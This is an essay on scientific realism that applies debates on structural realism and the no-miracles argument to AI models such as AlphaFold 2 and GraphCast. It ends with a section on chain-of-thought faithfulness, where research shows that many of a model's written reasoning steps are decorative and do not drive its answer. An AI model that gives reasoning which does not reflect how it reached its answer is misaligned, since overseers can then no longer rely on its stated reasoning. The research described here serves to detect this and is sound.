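Psillos kept more of Fresnel's theory by arguing that the word "ether" had referred to the electromagnetic field all along. This has some plausibility, because both fill space and carry light. But if a word refers to whatever causes the phenomena it was introduced to explain, it can hardly fail to refer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Aristotle would then have been talking about paths through curved spacetime when he discussed the natural motion of bodies. Worrall thought the question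 of reference missed the point, because a name can survive while nearly everything people believed about the thing it names changes.

### Knowing only structure

The philosopher James Ladyman distinguished two versions of structural realism in 1998. In the epistemic version, we can know only the structure of unobservable things. In the ontic version, which Ladyman and Steven French defend, structure is all there is, with no objects underneath it.

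The case for the ontic version comes mainly from quantum physics, where swapping two electrons doesn't count as a new arrangement. That makes it unclear whether electrons are individual things, and French and Ladyman think realists should not believe in objects whose status is so ambiguous. Chakravartty (2004), in *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, replies that physics doesn't settle what a table ultimately is either, yet people still believe in tables. The dispute doesn't affect how much credit a correct prediction earns, so only the epistemic version matters here.

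Bertrand Russell held an extreme epistemic version of this view in 1927. He argued that we have direct access only to our perceptions. If different perceptions always have different causes, and the relations between perceptions have the same structure as the relations between their causes, then we can know the structure of the causes and nothing more about them. By his definition, two collections have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that whenever two members of one collection stand in its relation, their partners stand in the other's relation, and vice versa. For example, three sisters ordered by age have the same structure as three stations ordered along a railway line.

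Frank Ramsey, a young Cambridge philosopher, found a way in 1929 to state a theory without naming its unobservable things. We replace each theoretical term with "some property" or "something". Take a very short caloric theory:

*Every warmed body contains extra caloric, and every body that contains extra caloric has expanded.*

Its Ramsey sentence is:

*There is some property that every warmed body has, and every body that has it has expanded.*

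In symbols, a theory Π(O₁…Oₙ; T₁…Tₘ), where the Os are observational terms and the Ts theoretical ones, becomes ∃t₁…∃tₘ Π(O₁…Oₙ; t₁…tₘ), where ∃ means "there exists". The new sentence implies everything about observable bodies that the theory did, and it still implies that something fills the role the theory gave to caloric. Around 1970 the philosopher Grover Maxwell proposed that we know unobservable things in this way, as whatever stands in the relations the theory describes.

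### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman pointed out that Russell's structural knowledge is almost empty. Suppose someone claims that there are exactly three unobserved things and that some relation orders them as first, second and third. Logicians usually treat a relation as the set of ordered pairs it holds between. Three things make nine ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations among them. Six of these are orderings, so if there are three things, some relation orders them.

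Suppose we claim only that some relation puts three things in order. Let the things be a teaspoon, the Moon and Napoleon's hat. One of the 512 two-place relations on them holds from the teaspoon to the Moon, from the teaspoon to the hat, from the Moon to the hat, and nowhere else, so it puts them in order. Any three things can be ordered this way, so unless we specify the relation, we learn only that there are three of them. If we claim that weight puts them in order, we could be wrong, because two of them might weigh the same.

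William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman showed in 1985 that Ramsey sentences have the same defect. The Ramsey sentence about warmed bodies is true exactly when there is a property that every warmed body has and only expanded bodies have. If warmed bodies always expand, having been warmed is such a property. The sentence therefore adds nothing to the observation that warmed bodies expand. Demopoulos and Friedman proved more generally that if a theory is consistent and everything it implies about observable things is true, its Ramsey sentence is also true, as long as the world contains enough things. They concluded that on Russell's view "only cardinality questions are open to discovery", meaning questions about how many things there are.

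Antirealists such as van Fraassen accept that good theories are right about what we can observe. If Newman's objection works, a structural realist who relies on Ramsey sentences believes little more than they do.

### What the replies cost

Worrall and Elie Zahar reply that the objection works only against someone who claims that all our knowledge is structural. A theory also contains ordinary observational words, so its Ramsey sentence can be false, as this one would be if a warmed rail shrank. But it can be false only in ways that an observer could notice, or because the world contains too few things. Worrall and Zahar accept that the Ramsey sentence expresses only the theory's empirical content, and argue that this is enough for a form of realism. It seems an antirealist could accept this view and object only to calling it realism.

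Michael Redhead replies that particular relations do exist among unobservable things, even though we know only their pattern. His reply is consistent, but it still leaves us knowing as little as Newman said.

Other philosophers, including Pierre Cruse, and Joseph Melia with Saatsi, keep more of the theory's vocabulary. Words like "extended" apply both to rails and to things too small to see, so we needn't replace them with "some property". The claim that the three unobserved things are in order of size could then be false. But if we accept that claim, we know more about these things than their pattern, because we also know that they have sizes. Demopoulos adds that the part of the theory expressed with "some property" still contributes only a claim about how many things there are.

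Melia and Saatsi also suggest counting only natural or causally significant properties and relations. The relation between the teaspoon, the Moon and the hat is neither, so it wouldn't make the claim true. This looks like the best reply, though logic doesn't settle which relations are natural, just as it didn't settle which vocabulary Schurz should use to divide a theory into parts. Demopoulos objects that scientists can also make significant claims about relations that aren't natural. Structural realists who accept this reply have to give up the idea that our knowledge is purely formal. That idea seems worth giving up, since Fresnel's equations were never purely formal. They relate the brightness of reflected light to the angle at which the light arrives.

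Ladyman avoids the objection by refusing to treat relations as sets of pairs, but he then has to explain relations without relying on the things they relate. Saatsi (2005), in *Re-thinking Scientific Realism*, finds the Ramsey sentence unappealing for a simpler reason. He thinks writing a theory as a list of axioms is not a natural way to understand the science people actually do.

### Can we separate structure from nature?

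Psillos objects to the distinction between a thing's structure and its nature. He argues that when scientists describe the nature of something, they normally list its basic properties and relations and then give equations for its behaviour. Physicists describe the electron by its mass, charge and spin and the equations that involve them. Someone who knew all of this would struggle to say what remained hidden about the electron's nature.

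Fresnel's equations are another example. There are two of them because light can vibrate in two directions at right angles to the ray. This seems to be a fact about the nature of light, since sound in air has no such pair of directions. A structural realist can answer that it is a fact about how two directions are related, but almost any claim about the nature of a thing could be restated as structural in that way.

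Chakravartty agrees with much of this but still distinguishes structures from natures. Salt in a dry jar has the capacity to dissolve in water. In his terms, that capacity comes from the salt's nature, and there is a structure only when salt and water are actually interacting. But anyone who learns how salt and water interact learns something about what salt is like, so we can't know structure without knowing something about natures.

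David Papineau objected that, on such a view, restricting belief to structural claims is "no restriction at all". Chakravartty replies that realists like Psillos were already structuralists without admitting it, since they too wanted to believe in the causal structure of the world. If Chakravartty is right, the useful question is which properties and relations to believe in, and we can't answer it just by calling them "structure".

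### Equations that survive only as approximations

Stemeroff (2022) quotes Psillos's further worry that scientists might keep old equations simply as "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". An equation that gives the right answers is worth keeping whether or not it describes anything unobservable, so its survival alone is weak evidence that it does. Both derivations also set the same quantities equal, which is better evidence because it shows that Fresnel's equation was more than a convenient summary of measurements.

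Few equations survive as neatly as Fresnel's, and even his don't hold for light so intense that it changes how the glass responds. Newton's formula for the energy of a moving body is less than 1% too low at a tenth of the speed of light, but at nine-tenths it gives less than a third of the right value. His equation for a planet's orbit reappears in general relativity with an extra term, which turns Mercury's orbit by an additional 43 seconds of arc per century. So Newton's structure survived only approximately, and structural realists need the idea of approximate truth too.

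Structural realists can use the idea of approximate truth more comfortably than other realists, because anyone can calculate how far apart two equations are. This also helps them answer Lyons's objection that Newton's instantaneous attraction earned a great deal of credit for his theory's success but doesn't exist. They can credit the equation, which is nearly right, and not the attraction.

Theories can share structure other than equations. Phlogiston theorists held that burning, breathing and the rusting of metals are processes of one kind, and that smelting reverses them. Lavoisier's oxygen theory kept this classification, although he thought burning bodies take in a gas instead of giving off phlogiston. Carnot's conclusion about engines similarly survived Clausius's new account of heat.

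But some successful theories leave very little structure to credit. Later physicists kept only the prediction from Kepler's account of the Sun's rotation, and little more than the formula from Sommerfeld's orbits.

In *Beyond Structural Realism*, the philosopher Newman (2006), not the mathematician of the same surname, argues that every version of structural realism ends up as empiricism, as full scientific realism, or as something trivial. He recommends believing in whatever correspondence an old theory has with its successor, which will be an equation in one case and something else in another. This fits the history better than a single rule would, but it requires a successor, so it doesn't help someone deciding what to believe about a theory that nobody has replaced.

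### Crediting properties

Chakravartty draws the line between detection properties and auxiliary properties, without referring to later theories. He calls a property causal if it disposes things to behave in certain ways, as mass disposes a body to resist a push. A detection property is a causal property that scientists have detected through its regular effects on their instruments. Any other property that a theory attributes to things is auxiliary. An auxiliary property may be real, and better instruments may detect it, but for now we should reserve judgement.

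To find the detection properties, he starts with the equations that describe how the instruments respond and asks what is the least that must be real for those equations to describe something. He calls this their minimal interpretation. For Fresnel's equations, his answer is the intensity and direction of the light. The ether and the electromagnetic field are both auxiliary as far as these equations go. He expects later theories to keep detection properties because later scientists will still have to account for the same readings.

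The minimum that has to be real isn't always obvious. A light meter responds to intensity, which is proportional to the square of the vibration's amplitude, so an interpretation in terms of intensity alone loses the minus sign in r = −0.2. But the sign has visible effects. A soap film much thinner than a wavelength of light looks black because the reflection from its front is reversed, the reflection from its back isn't, and the two cancel. Chakravartty concedes that the minimal interpretation may be hard to identify, and that hindsight makes it look easier than it was.

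His rule seems to give the right answer in some cases that troubled Psillos's criterion. Kepler's rays count as auxiliary, because his only evidence for them was the motion they were meant to explain. Carnot's assumption that all the heat leaving the boiler reaches the condenser also counts as auxiliary, since engineers in 1824 couldn't measure the two amounts well enough to compare them. A careful reader at the time could have used the rule to avoid both false beliefs. But both were needed to reach a correct conclusion, and calling them auxiliary doesn't explain how they led to it, so the rule leaves some successes looking like miracles.

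Saatsi, who examined the step from Fresnel to Maxwell in detail, explains that success by crediting what he calls success-fuelling properties, which different things can have in different ways. In his example, a lift's being overloaded is such a property, whatever the excess. *Eclectic realism* (Busch 2008) describes these as properties we identify by the part they play in laws. In the head-on calculation, for example, the property would belong to whatever has the same value on both sides of the surface and delivers energy in proportion to its square, with a factor 1.5 times greater in glass. The electric field fits this description, and the sideways motion of an elastic ether would too. Fresnel was right that light has such a property, but he wrongly attributed it to the ether.

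This credits more than the equation for reflected light, because it also explains why the equation holds, but it credits less than the ether. Busch objects that such a property has no causal power apart from the thing that has it, so it's unclear what it explains. In the lift example, the particular load stops the motor, and "being overloaded" exerts no extra force. The objection shows that the property isn't an additional cause, but "the lift was overloaded" is still a good explanation because it implies that a slightly different load would also have stopped the lift. Saatsi's property similarly explains why an ether and a field would both reflect 4%.

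### The equation for the rail

The assistant's multiplication amounts to the equation expansion = 0.000012 × length × temperature rise. A structural realist would credit this proportionality, which the caloric theorist of 1800 could also have written down. The equation covers more than the smallest sufficient part of the assistant's claim, because it also applies to a 20 m rail.

The measurement supports some parts of the equation better than others. The user tested one length and one temperature rise, and the 16.2 mm result would also fit a rule in which expansion grows with the square of the temperature rise, given a suitable constant. Only a second measurement, like the one in Glymour's test, would distinguish between the two rules.

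The assistant wrote this equation out in its reply, so whether similar structure exists among the numbers inside an AI model is a separate question. On Chakravartty's view, the user also learns that steel is disposed to lengthen when it gets warm, which is part of what steel is like. The structural realist gives no credit to the claim that atoms in warmer steel sit further apart. The evidence for that claim comes from crystallographers, who use X-rays to measure the spacing of the atoms at different temperatures.

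## Crediting a predictive model that states no theory

The assistant in the rail example wrote out an equation, so the user had something to credit besides the number. Many AI systems in science return only a prediction. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's amino acid sequence and returns its three-dimensional shape. The company's GraphCast takes recent weather and returns a ten-day forecast. AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026) reports that GraphCast beat the best operational forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast gives no reasons for its forecasts, and Scientific American's *AI Weather Forecasting Can't Replace Humans—Yet* notes that nobody can readily trace them back to its tens of millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

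A list of parameters contains no propositions, so it seems to have no posits to divide into working and idle ones. But something in the system produces the right answers, and the people who build it do use some theory. Andrews (2025) argues that machine learning is never theory-free, because learning from data can't start without conceptual or theoretical resources. For example, AlphaFold 2's designers built in the rule that the distance between two amino acids can't exceed the sum of their distances from a third.

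### A no-miracles argument for AI

In 2024 the philosophers Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel adapted the no-miracles argument to AI. They didn't claim that the original argument is sound, only that the AI version is about as good, so that a realist who accepts one should accept the other. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, who criticise the argument, set it out roughly as follows:

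1. An AI system that accurately represents what it is supposed to predict will probably succeed.
2. An AI system that doesn't will probably fail.
3. So a successful AI system probably represents its target accurately.

All three probabilities take into account how often AI systems in the same field succeed. This is meant to answer the objection that nobody knows how common true theories are. Nobody can observe how common accurate systems are either, but people can estimate it from how many systems succeed. Suppose accurate systems succeed 90% of the time, inaccurate ones succeed 10% of the time, and 30% of all systems succeed. Then a quarter of the systems are accurate. Out of 1,000 systems, 225 of the 250 accurate ones and 75 of the 750 inaccurate ones succeed, so 75% of the successful systems are accurate.

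The answer depends heavily on the second premise. If inaccurate systems succeed 20% of the time and the other figures stay the same, only 43% of successful systems are accurate. The overall success rate may also be hard to find, since developers have little reason to publish systems that failed.

The argument refers to accuracy rather than truth because a network contains no sentences that could be true. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel compare a network to a map, which isn't true or false but can show the Nile at the right length. Some critics reply that a map represents a river only because people intend it to. The three answer by citing a common view about brains, that a state inside a system represents something if that helps to explain how the system copes with its surroundings. Brain states can represent things without anyone intending them to, so the philosophers see no reason why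 a network's states couldn't.

They credit all the machinery a system uses. They defend this with the example of Le Verrier, whose calculations needed much more than Newton's law of gravitation, including a simplified model that treated planets as points. The law wouldn't explain a correct result if the rest had been badly wrong. And if the success supported the law in isolation, it would also support each of the laws of motion in isolation, which they think is misguided. They conclude that the best explanation of a success is that the representations behind it are accurate on the whole, though some may be bad, such as the Titius-Bode law.

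Believing only that a model is accurate on the whole is convenient for AI, because nobody has to find a theory inside the network. But it doesn't identify which parts deserve belief, which is what selective realists wanted. Knowing that Le Verrier's work was accurate on the whole would not have helped an astronomer in 1846 decide whether to believe his figure for Neptune's distance, which was wrong.

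AlphaFold 2 is their main case. In the CASP14 competition, where organisers compare predicted protein shapes with measured ones, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The runner-up's was 2.8. AlphaFold 2 works in two stages:

- The first stage compares the protein with evolutionary relatives and known structures. It produces two tables of numbers, one of which holds information about how the parts of the protein are likely to lie in relation to one another.
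- The second stage turns these tables into positions for the atoms and refines them repeatedly.

The final positions would hardly be so good if the tables regularly described impossible shapes. So there is a fair case that the tables represent protein shapes, and here the argument does support belief in a particular part of the system. But it doesn't show what the network learned about how sequences determine shapes, and the philosophers admit that little is known about this.

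They also mention that someone could build a version for selective realists. A structural realist's version would only work if the information inside a network can represent structures in the world. They think it can, but they don't argue that a network's success shows it represents those structures correctly.

### Representation without being about anything

Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026), in *Explaining AI's successes*, replace representations with quasi-representations, things that would be representations if they were about something. For example, a tree's rings are wider for years of good growth, whether or not we call the rings "about" the weather. Some pattern of numbers inside GraphCast might likewise rise and fall with the strength of a storm. The new argument concludes only that successful systems contain such patterns, so its defenders no longer have to explain how a network's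 numbers could be about proteins or storms.

Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel consider this argument weaker than their first and therefore more plausible. They say it suits selective realists and antirealists alike, because quasi-representation can be understood as requiring very little. Its appeal to antirealists should make a realist suspicious. If a quasi-representation is any inner pattern that correlates with the weather, then a good forecast is itself one, and the argument adds almost nothing to the observation that GraphCast forecasts well. The Ramsey sentence had much the same problem. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend their argument against the charge of triviality, but a selective realist needs a stronger version, on which particular inner patterns match particular features of the weather that nobody entered as input or read off as output.

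Kieval (2026) argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that a network's design matters more than its success. Scientists normally learn about the world by interpreting a model's parts, as when they take a point in Le Verrier's calculation to stand for a planet. In Kieval's view, people who apply a general-purpose network to scientific data don't do this, so the network gives predictions without being a scientific representation of anything. When a design encodes theory, as AlphaFold 2's does with its rule about distances, there is some reason to think that the network learned real features of proteins, even if nobody can say which.

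This gives some of the credit back to ordinary propositions. The rule about distances is a posit, and engineers could apply a version of the deletion test by retraining the network without it. If the predictions got worse, the rule had contributed to them. The test wouldn't show much about whether the rule is true, since it is a theorem of geometry, but engineers could test a doubtful assumption about proteins in the same way.

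### Prediction or accommodation?

The no-miracles argument works best with novel predictions, and Pizzochero and Ratti doubt that AI systems make many. Engineers call every output a prediction, even those Psillos would call accommodations. Training selects one setting of the parameters from all the possible ones, though it doesn't build a theory. So a correct output is an accommodation if training selected the parameters to give that output for that input, and a prediction otherwise.

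By this definition every correct answer about an unseen input looks like a prediction. Pizzochero and Ratti disagree, because training selects a network for the patterns in its data, and a new input may contain the same patterns. They make the point with an experiment. They trained a small image-recognition network to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using up to 32,000 patches of stained tissue from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. Then they tested it on two kinds of patches that it had not processed in training:

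| Test patches | AUC |
|---|---|
| Slides from Radboud that they had held back | 0.98 |
| 34,904 patches from another Dutch hospital, Canisius Wilhelmina | 0.94 |

The AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen cancerous patch a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The figures are averages over five training runs.

The two hospitals prepare and stain their slides differently. Pizzochero and Ratti think the network learned some patterns peculiar to Radboud's slides and others that go with cancer at either hospital. A held-back Radboud patch contains only the kinds of patterns the network was trained on, so they count a correct answer about it as pure accommodation. The Canisius patches mix familiar and unfamiliar patterns, so correct answers about them are partly accommodation and partly prediction. An answer about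 a patch with no familiar patterns would be a pure prediction, but it could be right only by luck.

They also propose a score for how far an answer leans towards prediction. Just before its final step, the network reduces each patch to 512 numbers, which they treat as a point in space. The score is the average distance from a new patch to its nearest training patches, divided by the largest possible distance, so it ranges from 0, when the new patch coincides with those training patches, to 1. Using the ten nearest patches, the median score at Canisius was 0.11 for correct answers, with a maximum of 0.36, and 0.19 for wrong answers. Among the correct answers, the network's confidence fell steadily as the score rose.

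Their second test used ESM-2, a 650-million-parameter network from Meta that fills in missing amino acids in proteins much as a language model fills in words. They took 300 proteins with database entries dated 2026, about five years after ESM-2's training data ends, and hid 15% of each sequence. For the 5,583 amino acids that ESM-2 filled in correctly, the median score was between 0.16 and 0.22, depending on how many neighbours they counted. They measured distances to a sample of 10,000 older proteins because the full training set was too big, and a larger set could only have lowered the scores. Most proteins new to a database are relatives of old ones, so a date after training ended is weak evidence of novelty.

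Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that most successes of machine learning lean towards accommodation. The protein test makes this plausible, but the score is less informative than it looks, because it measures familiarity with the network's own numbers. A network that had learned exactly what distinguishes cancerous tissue, and discarded everything else, would place every new cancer right beside the old ones, so all its successes would score as accommodations. The correctly classified Canisius patches scored almost the same as those from Radboud (0.19 against 0.18 with a thousand neighbours). Pizzochero and Ratti read this as further evidence of accommodation. It could equally mean that the differences in staining had mostly dropped out of the network's calculation by the point where familiarity was measured, which is what a doctor would want.

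They worry that their account applies too widely and would also cover Einstein's theory, which predicted that the Sun bends starlight and shares many patterns with the older data about gravity. They answer that Einstein also chose his theory to satisfy principles that didn't come from those data, while the constraints on a network are generic. The constraints on the tissue network are generic, but those on AlphaFold 2 are less so, because its designers built in facts about geometry and evolution.

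### What a change of hospital shows

Success at the second hospital is still better evidence than success at the first, and Pizzochero and Ratti agree. A network that relied on Radboud's staining would do just as well on held-back Radboud slides, so good results there don't show which patterns the network used. At Canisius, the patterns specific to Radboud are missing or different, and the network still nearly always ranked the patches correctly.

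Suppose someone thinks the network is equally likely to rely on staining or on something common to both hospitals, and that a high score at Canisius has a chance of 0.1 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The high score then raises the chance that the network relies on something common to both from 0.5 to 0.89. A high score on the Radboud slides would have left that chance near 0.5, because it was about equally likely in either case.

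This is a deletion test in which the deleted part is the hospital's habits. It resembles the way Newton's law earned credit by working with different assumptions in different problems. But the test can only rule out patterns that differ between the hospitals. If both hospitals happened to cut or photograph cancerous tissue in some special way, the network could rely on that and still pass. Testing the network at hospitals with other equipment, or in other countries, would rule out more such patterns.

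Pizzochero and Ratti think this creates a dilemma for the AI no-miracles argument. If success means novel prediction in the strict sense, AI systems almost never succeed. If it means correct answers in changed conditions, the successes are mostly accommodations, which training explains without a miracle.

The first half of the dilemma seems right. The second half is weaker, because training explains why the network fits the patterns at Radboud, but not why those patterns should also work at Canisius. The obvious explanation is that some of them are associated with cancer. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel make a similar point about AlphaFold 2. Its training explains how DeepMind came to have a good predictor, but the finished network would predict just as well if it had simply appeared on a server, so something about the network itself must explain why it predicts well.

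So success in changed conditions gives some support to a fairly modest claim, that the network's answers depend on something the two hospitals share and that this is associated with cancer. It doesn't show that the network represents tumour cells.

### Predicting orbits without a force

In physics, researchers can check whether a successful network learned the right theory. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting their suns under Newton's law of gravitation, and trained a network to predict each next position. The network's R², where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, was above 0.9999, even for solar systems that were not in the training data.

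They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics. They reasoned that someone who has learned a theory will use it to extend a few new examples to other cases. So they trained the network a little further on a small sample of the forces acting on planets and had it predict the remaining forces, which it did poorly. Next they trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described its answers. They repeated this on five separate samples and got a different law each time. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and three of the five didn't include the distance between the planet and the sun. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

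A strong no-miracles argument would have gone wrong here, because the network doesn't seem to have learned Newton's law, even though that law generated all the data and the network's success was extraordinary. But Rowbottom and his colleagues claim only that a system accurately represents what its task requires, and this task required positions. Kepler could predict positions from ellipses without any idea of gravitational force. Such predictions don't use the force, so their success is not evidence for it.

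Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained networks on records of games until the networks nearly always chose legal moves, then trained one further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The network had apparently kept about as much of the board as it needed for its task. This is close to the smallest sufficient part that Vickers looked for in old theories, except that here training seems to have removed the rest.

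Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, thinks we should expect such results. A large network can fit its data in many ways, training usually finds a patchwork of local solutions first, and once the predictions are good, training does little to replace the patchwork with one general rule. A network can find the general rule when training strongly favours simpler solutions and there is a regularity to discover, as some networks do with modular arithmetic (sums that wrap round, like hours on a clock). Where there is only a patchwork, success in one region is poor evidence about another. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), Freeborn still counts this as understanding, because the network tracks real regularities, though it is less unified than the understanding science aims for.

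### Looking for the working parts

The test with new forces shows how a network extends what it has learned to another task, but not what it used to predict the orbits. Finding that out requires looking inside the network. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Kepler to Newton* and found one likely reason for the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training, its internal map of positions was rough, and a network needs to work out distances reliably to work out gravity.

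Liu and colleagues gave their own networks exact coordinates, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. Then they applied linear probes. A probe is a simple formula, a weighted sum, that researchers fit to the numbers inside a network to see whether they can read off some quantity. The R² of the best probes was:

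| Quantity | Network with 2 positions | Network with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When predicting orbits, a network given a long history of past positions seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would have, while a network given two positions seems to work from the force, as Newton would have. The network with the long history made smaller errors, so a realist who credited the better predictor with the deeper theory would have chosen the wrong network.

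The force result is less surprising than it looks, because over a short time step the force on a planet is nearly proportional to its next position minus twice its present position plus its previous one. A network that has the previous and present positions and correctly predicts the next therefore has almost everything a probe needs to recover the force's direction and strength. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used a simpler set of orbits than Vafa and colleagues, and that a probe can find only what researchers already know to look for.

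A probe also can't show that the network uses the quantity it finds. Vafa and colleagues note that researchers may be able to read many quantities off the same internal numbers without learning which ones affect the output. Activation patching can test this. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy some internal numbers from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes. If copying the numbers that encode the force changes the planet's predicted motion as a different force would, the network uses the force to make that prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the network probably doesn't use the force there.

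Researchers can get much better evidence about a network than historians can get about Kepler or Laplace, because they can repeat its calculation exactly and change one thing at a time. Historians have to guess at premises that nobody wrote down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a trained network as containing an implicit explanation that researchers can extract. They distinguish an account that just gives the same outputs as the network from one whose steps match the network's. Only the second kind would let a selective realist say which parts deserve credit for the network's success.

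But networks don't come divided into labelled parts. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers have to decide what to count as a part before they can test it, much as Schurz had to choose a vocabulary for dividing up theories. A network may also have two routes to the same answer. Removing only one would change nothing, so both would look idle unless someone removed them together. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that explaining a system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, and they want researchers to work out how its parts are organised.

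Kieval points out that even a complete success would explain the network, not its subject. If patching showed that the tissue network depends on the size of cell nuclei, we would have learned about the network. To learn about cancer, we would also need the network's success at the second hospital, which is a reason to think that whatever it depends on is correlated with cancer there too. Pathologists could then check by measuring the nuclei.

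## Which of its stated reasoning steps an AI's answer depended on

Networks are hard to divide into parts, but a chain of thought is already divided into sentences. Researchers can therefore run a version of Psillos's deletion test on it without looking at the numbers inside the network.

### Support, dependence and truth

A reasoning step supports an answer if it would give us a reason to accept the answer, supposing the step were true. Whether the answer depended on the step is a separate matter, and so is whether the step is true. Here are some things an assistant might write before it answers that the rail lengthens by 16.2 mm:

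| Step | Supports the answer? | Did the answer depend on it? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30,000 × 45 × 0.000012 = 16.2", from a model that has memorised the exercise and would print 16.2 anyway | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Workers laid this rail on 16 February", from a model whose answers drift towards any number it has just written | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Steel lengthens by 24 millionths per degree, and the rail warms by 22.5 degrees", from a model that multiplies whatever it has written | Yes | Yes | No |

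A reader can check whether a step supports the answer by following the arithmetic, and whether the step is true by looking up the rate. Neither check shows whether the model's answer depended on the step. To find that out, someone has to change the step and see what the model answers.

### Altering a step and asking again

The method goes back to Tamera Lanham and colleagues, who in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut chains short or put mistakes into them, then recorded whether the model still gave the same answer. ("Faithfulness" is the usual word for how well a model's stated reasoning matches whatever produced its answer.) Later researchers mostly intervene on single steps, in one of these ways:

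- **Corrupting.** They change "45 degrees" to "43 degrees", give the altered chain back to the model and ask for the answer.
- **Deleting.** They remove the sentence and ask again.
- **Resampling.** They cut the chain just before the step and have the model write on from there, often a hundred times, to see how the answers vary when the step comes out differently.

Some researchers record only whether the answer changes, which works for any model they can send questions to. Others record the probability the model assigns to the answer, which also detects small drops in confidence but requires access to those probabilities.

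Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, use probabilities. (An "aha moment" is a point where a model stops to re-check its work, often with the word "wait".) They take a step *s* and the steps before it, which they call the context *C*. They drop everything after *s*, add the words "The final result is", and read off the probability of *y\**, the answer the model gave with its whole chain. They do this with the step and the context each either intact or altered, where altering means shifting the numbers by up to 3. The True-Thinking Score is

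TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y\* | C, s) − P(y\* | C, s′)| + |P(y\* | C′, s) − P(y\* | C′, s′)| )

where *s′* and *C′* are the altered versions. The first difference measures how much the model needs the step when the earlier steps are sound. The second measures how far the step can lead the model to the answer when they are not. The score ignores the sign of each difference, because a step that pushes the model away from its answer has still influenced it.

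Suppose that after its multiplication the assistant adds a check: the rail gains 0.36 mm per degree, and 0.36 × 45 = 16.2. With invented probabilities for the answer 16.2, the calculation might go like this:

| | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The score is ½ × (0.03 + 0.55) = 0.29. Someone who altered only the check would have found a difference of 0.03 and wrongly concluded that the answer did not depend on it.

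Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work with logits, the raw scores that a model gives every possible next fragment of text before it turns them into probabilities. They calculate how far the correct answer is ahead:

LD = (highest logit of a correct fragment − highest logit of any other fragment) / S

Here S is the typical spread of the model's logits, averaged over unaltered chains. Then they corrupt a step, remove all the later steps, and calculate the Normalized Logit Difference Decay:

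NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

If the correct fragment leads by 6 with the clean chain and by 1.5 with the corrupted one, NLDD is 75, meaning the lead shrank by three quarters. A negative value means the model became more confident of the correct answer after the corruption. Ye and colleagues introduced S to make different models comparable, but S is the same in both leads, so it cancels out of the last formula. The models are on a common scale because the formula divides by the clean lead.

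### Steps that make no difference

Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models, the largest with about a trillion parameters, mainly on mathematics. They call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, which means that altering it moved the probability of the answer by at most half a percentage point, averaged over the two tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

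One of them comes from a smaller Nemotron model, which had simplified a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checked the result. Changing a 1 to a 4 in the check, along with other edits, moved the model's confidence by less than a hundred-billionth. In a post about an earlier version of the work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues reported that about 12% of the self-checking steps in one Qwen model and 21% in a Nemotron model scored below 0.005.

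The wording of a step doesn't reveal whether the model uses it. Zhao and colleagues found a pattern in the internal numbers that separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. They added this pattern to a 7-billion-parameter model's internal numbers while it read corrupted steps it had been ignoring. With the text unchanged, adding the pattern in the most effective layer made the model abandon its correct answer in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random pattern of the same size.

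They also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished chains and gave the rest back to the model, which lost little accuracy. Removing the highest-scoring steps instead quickly ruined its accuracy. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 of the chains shortened by removing low-scoring steps. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while the average length of its reasoning fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488. The paper's abstract reports a 66% cut, but that is roughly the share that remained.

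The score probably undercounts useful steps near the start of a chain. Zhao and colleagues drop everything after the step, so they are measuring whether the model can give the final answer at that point, and early in a long problem it usually can't. The probability of the right answer is then close to zero whether or not the step is intact, so the step scores close to zero even if all the later work depends on it. This might partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. It also weakens the evidence from shortening finished chains, since the later steps already contain the results of the earlier ones. The training result is better evidence that the model could do without many of its steps, because there it had to write the shorter chains itself.

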